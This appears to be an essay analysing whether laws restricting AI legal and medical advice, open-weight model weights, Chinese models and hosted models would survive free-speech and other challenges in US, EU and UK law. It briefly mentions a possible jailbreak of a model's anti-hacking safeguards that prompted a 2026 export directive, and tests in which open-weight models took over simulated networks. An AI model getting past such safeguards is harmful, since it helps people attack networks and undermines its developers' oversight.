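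NOHARM found severe harm rates of 8.9% for GPT-5.5 and 24.5% for the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick. If a ban led some GPT-5.5 users to switch to Llama 4 Maverick and the rest to stop using AI, the number of severely harmful AI answers would rise only if more than 36% switched (8.9 ÷ 24.5). So large a shift to local models seems unlikely. This is a rough illustration, because Llama 4 Maverick is an older model and too large for most homes, and the estimate ignores what people who stopped using AI would do instead.

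An advice rule could still apply to some local models. A company might sell a phone app called "Pocket Lawyer" that contains an open-weight model and works offline. The company would not see users' conversations, but it would have chosen the model, written its instructions and advertised the app. New York's first text covered anyone who "deploys" a chatbot, and a court could well have applied that to such a company. A state could sue the company or ask Apple to remove the app, but it would have neither option against a tenant who downloaded Gemma and asked it for legal advice.

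## Whether such restrictions are lawful

New York could easily sue a chatbot's operator, but the operator could argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. The outcome would depend heavily on which of three tests the judge applied.

| Test | When judges apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
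| Intermediate scrutiny | The law regulates speech, but not because of its topic or message | An important aim, and not substantially more speech restricted than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech by topic or message | A compelling aim and a narrowly drawn law |

Governments nearly always pass the rational-basis test and rarely pass strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the evidence matters most.

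### Advice as speech or conduct

Surgery is conduct, so a state ban on amateur surgery raises no free-speech question. Advice is harder to classify, because the adviser only talks or writes. Some courts used to give "professional speech" less protection than other speech, but the Supreme Court rejected that category 5–4 in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about the state's free and low-cost abortions. The majority held that professionals have ordinary free-speech rights, with two exceptions. A state can require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about their services, and it can regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, for example by making surgeons explain the risks before they operate.

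The most relevant case on legal advice is the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), which is about human volunteers. Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70% to 90% of them the person sued never appears and loses automatically. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train people without law licenses to give defendants free help filling in the state's one-page answer form. Everyone agreed that this would be the unauthorized practice of law.

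New York's attorney general argued that the law regulated conduct, namely applying legal knowledge to a client's case, which happens before anyone speaks. The judges concluded that it regulated speech, because the state presumably wouldn't prosecute a volunteer who worked out the advice but never gave it. But they found that the law applied regardless of topic or message, because it covers advice to creditors and debtors alike and lets anyone publish a general guide. They therefore told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

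New York won under that test in March 2026, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* reports that the trial judge found the law did enough to protect consumers. Upsolve has appealed again. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the important question is whether New York must produce evidence that the volunteers' advice harms anyone. If it must, a ban on AI legal advice would be hard to defend at present, because no published trial seems to have measured whether such advice helps or hurts tenants.

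On March 30, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's earlier petition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Chiles wanted to help clients who sought such a change. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it "treatment". Colorado let counselors support a gender transition but not help a client resist one, so the law discriminated by viewpoint as applied to Chiles. The Court sent the case back to be judged under a much stricter test than the lower courts had used.

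NetChoice, a technology trade group, reads the ruling broadly, arguing that legislatures can no longer bar AI systems from making certain recommendations by calling those recommendations business conduct. NetChoice is right that the label does not protect such a law, but a law that regulates speech can still be valid. Colorado had taken a side in a dispute, whereas S7263 would have barred chatbots from advising either landlords or tenants. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law on what doctors and counselors tell patients would raise a "different and more difficult question" and might face a less strict test.

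Writing for the majority, Gorsuch noted that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications for entering a profession. The AI advice laws resemble those laws more than Colorado's did. But he also pointed out that the first state bill to license counselors dates only from 1976, so tradition would give a state less support for a ban on AI therapy than for a ban on AI medicine. He also distinguished malpractice suits, because the patient must prove that a breach of the professional's duty caused an injury. A law that made operators liable for harm caused by careless answers would therefore be easier to defend than one that banned the answers.

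### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected

The Upsolve and Chiles cases concerned speech by people, while *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the output of chatbots. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died after talking to Character.AI characters sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment protected their output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

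The same month, a Georgia judge took the more conventional approach of applying ordinary defamation law, including its First Amendment limits, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false account of an embezzlement claim against the radio host Mark Walters. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had shown the journalist warnings about its errors. Neither decision binds other courts, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

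One argument against First Amendment protection for AI output is that it is nobody's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject. A law that blocked that answer would not clearly suppress anyone's message. The essay accepts that some laws on AI output could still be unconstitutional.

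Those who argue that the First Amendment protects AI output can rely on the listener's rights instead of the speaker's. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, discusses both a right to information and the operator's right to editorial control. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request communist propaganda from abroad in writing before the post office would deliver it. The ruling protected the people who wanted to read it. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord has missed a deadline has a similar interest, whether or not a language model can express views of its own. This argument seems better than treating each sentence from ChatGPT as OpenAI's own opinion, since OpenAI would probably not want a wrong diagnosis treated that way.

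### New York's bill and the therapy bans

If a chatbot's answers have no protection, all of the advice laws are probably valid. If the answers have the same protection as a volunteer's advice, some of the laws are much more likely to be valid than others.

The amended S7263, which would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, is the easiest of the proposals to defend in court. States can punish fraud and misleading advertising, and a false claim to hold a medical license is close to both. The main legal risk is that the bill could also restrict fiction. A user who asks for a scene with a fictional doctor isn't deceived, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a lie doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The bill reduces this risk by covering only impersonation that would be unlawful if a person did it.

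New York's federal courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to the bill's original ban on substantive advice while *Upsolve* stands. The state could argue that it was extending a valid law to machines. A challenger could reply that the ban would suppress correct answers along with wrong ones, and that less restrictive options, such as liability for carelessness, were available. The bill required an injury before anyone could sue, as malpractice law does, but it didn't require fault. The outcome looks uncertain. The early Assembly version, which barred "any medical or psychological advice", would have been easier to challenge because it singled out speech by topic.

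Illinois's law is also open to challenge. It covers conversations meant to "improve" someone's mental health, which includes a lot of speech, and it exempts religious counseling, so a challenger could argue that it favors some messages over others. The state's best answer is that the law doesn't favor one therapeutic recommendation over another. Nevada's ban on saying that an AI system can provide professional mental health care is safe as long as such claims are misleading. But if trials showed that a particular chatbot treated depression as well as therapists do, the ban would forbid a true statement about a lawful product, and courts give truthful advertising considerable protection.

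Lawsuits under existing licensing law may produce an answer sooner. The woman in Nippon Life's case against OpenAI filed 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices with ChatGPT's help, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The first point doesn't help OpenAI much, since only someone without a license can commit unauthorized practice. The free-speech defense is also uncertain here, because the Second Circuit expressly left open whether drafting court papers for someone is speech or conduct. A chatbot that tells a tenant "you are owed the deposit" may therefore have more protection than one that writes the claim.

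Hickey (2026), in *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, describes a less confrontational route, asking a court for permission. In 2024 South Carolina's highest court approved a three-year program by the civil rights group NAACP in which trained volunteers without law licenses advise tenants facing eviction. The group had promised to limit the advice, provide data on the results and have lawyers supervise the volunteers. Hickey contrasts this with Upsolve's constitutional challenge, which has left its volunteers unable to advise anyone. An AI company could make a similar request, but it would struggle to have a lawyer review millions of conversations.

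### Weights as speech

The cases on computer code arose from disputes over encryption and DVD copying. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that encryption source code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its export rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is binding in the Sixth Circuit, the court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

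*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most relevant case for a ban on weights. The Second Circuit agreed that the DVD-decrypting program DeCSS was speech, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the order against *2600* magazine targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. The court upheld the order under that standard.

Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers can't read them as they can read DeCSS. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, while people use source code to express ideas to each other. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, in which case restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny.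 That seems a stretch, since a detailed model of a protected activity need not itself be protected. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) and several other recent papers treat the question as open.

A better argument is that people use weights to produce speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but probably does protect text people produce with a language model as a tool. Someone who uses Gemma to draft a letter to a newspaper is speaking, much as someone with a typewriter is. A ban on every open-weight model would take that tool away from millions of harmless users, while a ban on models that fail a safety test would leave them plenty of others. A court applying intermediate scrutiny could strike down the broader ban and uphold the narrower one for that reason.

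The government would also have to show that the danger is real. It could cite official tests in which open-weight models took over simulated networks, and Britain's report of a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Its evidence on biology would be much weaker, since the main laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. But judges often defer to officials' predictions about national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court treated expert advice to terrorist groups as speech and applied a demanding test, but still upheld the ban on giving it.

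### A license to publish

A law that requires approval before publication is called a prior restraint. Courts distrust such laws more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what an official blocks. Mark and Scher classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, even though Scher works for MIRI, which favors strict limits on AI development.

That classification doesn't make every licensing scheme invalid. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film-censorship board, the censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and bear the burden of proof there. The SAFE and MONITOR bills would be much easier to defend if they had clear technical standards, firm deadlines and prompt review by a judge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections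 into any license for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because it would add little to the regulator's work and could keep a court from striking down the law.

The current federal review lacks at least one such protection. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If weights are speech, a secret standard for approving them is among the hardest to defend.

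In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

### Keeping a model at home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's home for evidence of illegal betting found obscene films. The Supreme Court held that a state could not punish him merely for having them there, though it could punish people who sold them. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the justices refused to extend that rule to sexual images of children, because possession supports a market that depends on child abuse and the images keep harming the victims.

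A ban on possessing a general-purpose model fits neither case well. No child or other victim appears in the weights of Qwen4, so Ohio's reasons don't apply. But a footnote in *Stanley* says that governments could still ban possession of guns, drugs and stolen goods, and might have compelling reasons to ban possession of some recorded material, such as defense secrets. A judge would have to decide whether a file that can help someone attack a network is more like a film or a gun.

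The closest ruling on AI concerns possession of a model's output, not of the model itself. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home, and the government appealed.

*Stanley* protects keeping material at home but may not protect acquiring it. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on importing obscene films, even for private use. Congress might therefore be able to stop an American from downloading a model from China but not to punish them for keeping it. Congress would at least have the power to legislate, because in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court let it ban marijuana grown at home for personal use.

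### Chinese models and the president's powers

The president has several ways to act against Chinese models without a new statute, but they fit published weights badly.

Export controls restrict what leaves the country, and the Commerce Department's rules exclude software and technology that anyone can get without restriction, including by download. Gomes says analysts have pointed to this exclusion for published weights since January 2025 without finding a workable way to close it. The department could narrow its own exclusion, but that would bring back the constitutional argument from *Bernstein*. The department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was added in January 2025, yet Hugging Face could still run the company's GLM-5.2 model for its investigation in July 2026. A listing alone therefore doesn't seem to stop Americans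 from using a company's published weights, despite reports that they would need a license.

Sanctions can block imports and payments, but Congress limited that power in 1988. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it to block parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is undecided whether model weights count as informational materials. The Treasury Department's rules limit the exemption to material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. A finished file of weights meets that condition but a hosted Chinese chatbot's future answers do not, so sanctions should work better against the chatbot.

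Officials have restricted foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus programs in the United States, under an order based on the same emergency powers. The department said that people who kept using the programs would face no penalty.

Congress can override the Berman Amendment. In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided unanimously on January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied and upheld Congress's TikTok law under intermediate scrutiny. The justices relied on the risk that China's government might obtain the data TikTok collected from 170 million Americans. That reason would support a law against DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sends conversations to China, but not one against a copy of DeepSeek running offline in the United States. Congress would need another reason to ban the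 copy. Concern about hidden flaws or hacking ability would be legitimate, but a ban meant to keep Chinese censorship or propaganda from Americans would closely resemble the law that the Court struck down in *Lamont*.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government has used export controls to cut off AI models only once, and those models were American and hosted. On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Khawam describes the directive as a license requirement covering every foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so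 it switched the models off for everyone.

Including foreigners inside the country was not new. Under a long-standing rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that as many as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so an order like this could bar many of a company's engineers from its own product. Those who have become citizens or permanent residents would not count as foreign.

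The harder question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. The department could reply that some of Mythos 5's answers, such as working attack code, may be controlled technology, but that would not explain blocking a request for a recipe. The US government later reversed the ban on Fable 5, and no court ruled on it. A challenge would have been difficult anyway, because the export-control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual procedure for suing federal agencies.

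Customers might have tried to bring their own lawsuits. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball asking who outside the laboratories has standing, meaning an injury direct enough to bring such a case. A researcher who lost access mid-project would be a plausible candidate.

The directive shows how much more power the government has over hosted models than over open-weight ones. A letter to one company made two models unavailable worldwide within hours, based on a legal theory that no judge had tested. The same letter about GLM-5.2 could have bound only Americans who hosted or distributed it.

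### The strongest and weakest proposals

The table gives a rough forecast of how each kind of measure would fare in American courts.

| Measure | Main legal difficulty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on posing as a licensed professional (amended S7263, Tennessee) | Fictional characters | Strong |
| Liability for careless advice | Deciding what counts as careless | Strong |
| Ban on licensed-type advice (first S7263) | Suppresses correct answers too | Uncertain |
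| Ban on AI therapy (Illinois) | Broad definition; short history of licensing | Uncertain |
| Testing before release (SAFE, MONITOR) | Prior restraint | Fairly strong, with clear standards and quick court review |
| Sanctions on published Chinese weights | Berman Amendment | Weak |
| Statute against downloading any Chinese model (Hawley's S. 321) | Covers harmless models; right to receive information | Weak, unless courts defer on security |
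| Ban on all open-weight models | Restricts far more than the danger requires | Weak |
| Ban on possessing a general-purpose model at home | *Stanley v. Georgia* | Weak if weights are speech |

These forecasts could change quickly, because no American appeals court appears to have decided any of the following:

- whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers;
- whether it protects weights;
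- whether weights are "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment;
- whether access to a hosted model is an export.

If a court ruled that weights are purely functional, most of the legally weak measures in the table would survive, but the sanctions would remain in doubt because their legality depends on a statute.

### Europe and Britain

European courts protect speech too, but they balance it more openly against other interests. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as protecting health or national security. A ban on AI diagnosis would probably be more likely to survive a court challenge there than in the United States. An EU country would find it harder to ban open-weight models on its own, because the AI Act is meant to stop member states from adding restrictions on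 AI systems that the Act doesn't authorize.

The EU is also extending liability. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that treats AI systems as products and holds developers strictly liable as manufacturers, as Graylin and Rosenwasser note. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many hobbyists who publish modified models. It is less clear whether the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the older directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An operator could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is like the newspaper's bad advice, while an injured user could reply that the software that wrote the answer is now a product.

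Britain restricts less advice to begin with. In England and Wales, the law reserves only six legal activities for authorised people, including conducting litigation for someone else. Anyone may give ordinary legal advice, so a chatbot can advise a tenant about a deposit. It is a crime to pretend to be a registered doctor, but there is no general ban on giving medical advice without being one. British law is therefore already close to the amended S7263. If Parliament banned chatbot advice or open-weight models, judges could declare the law incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down.
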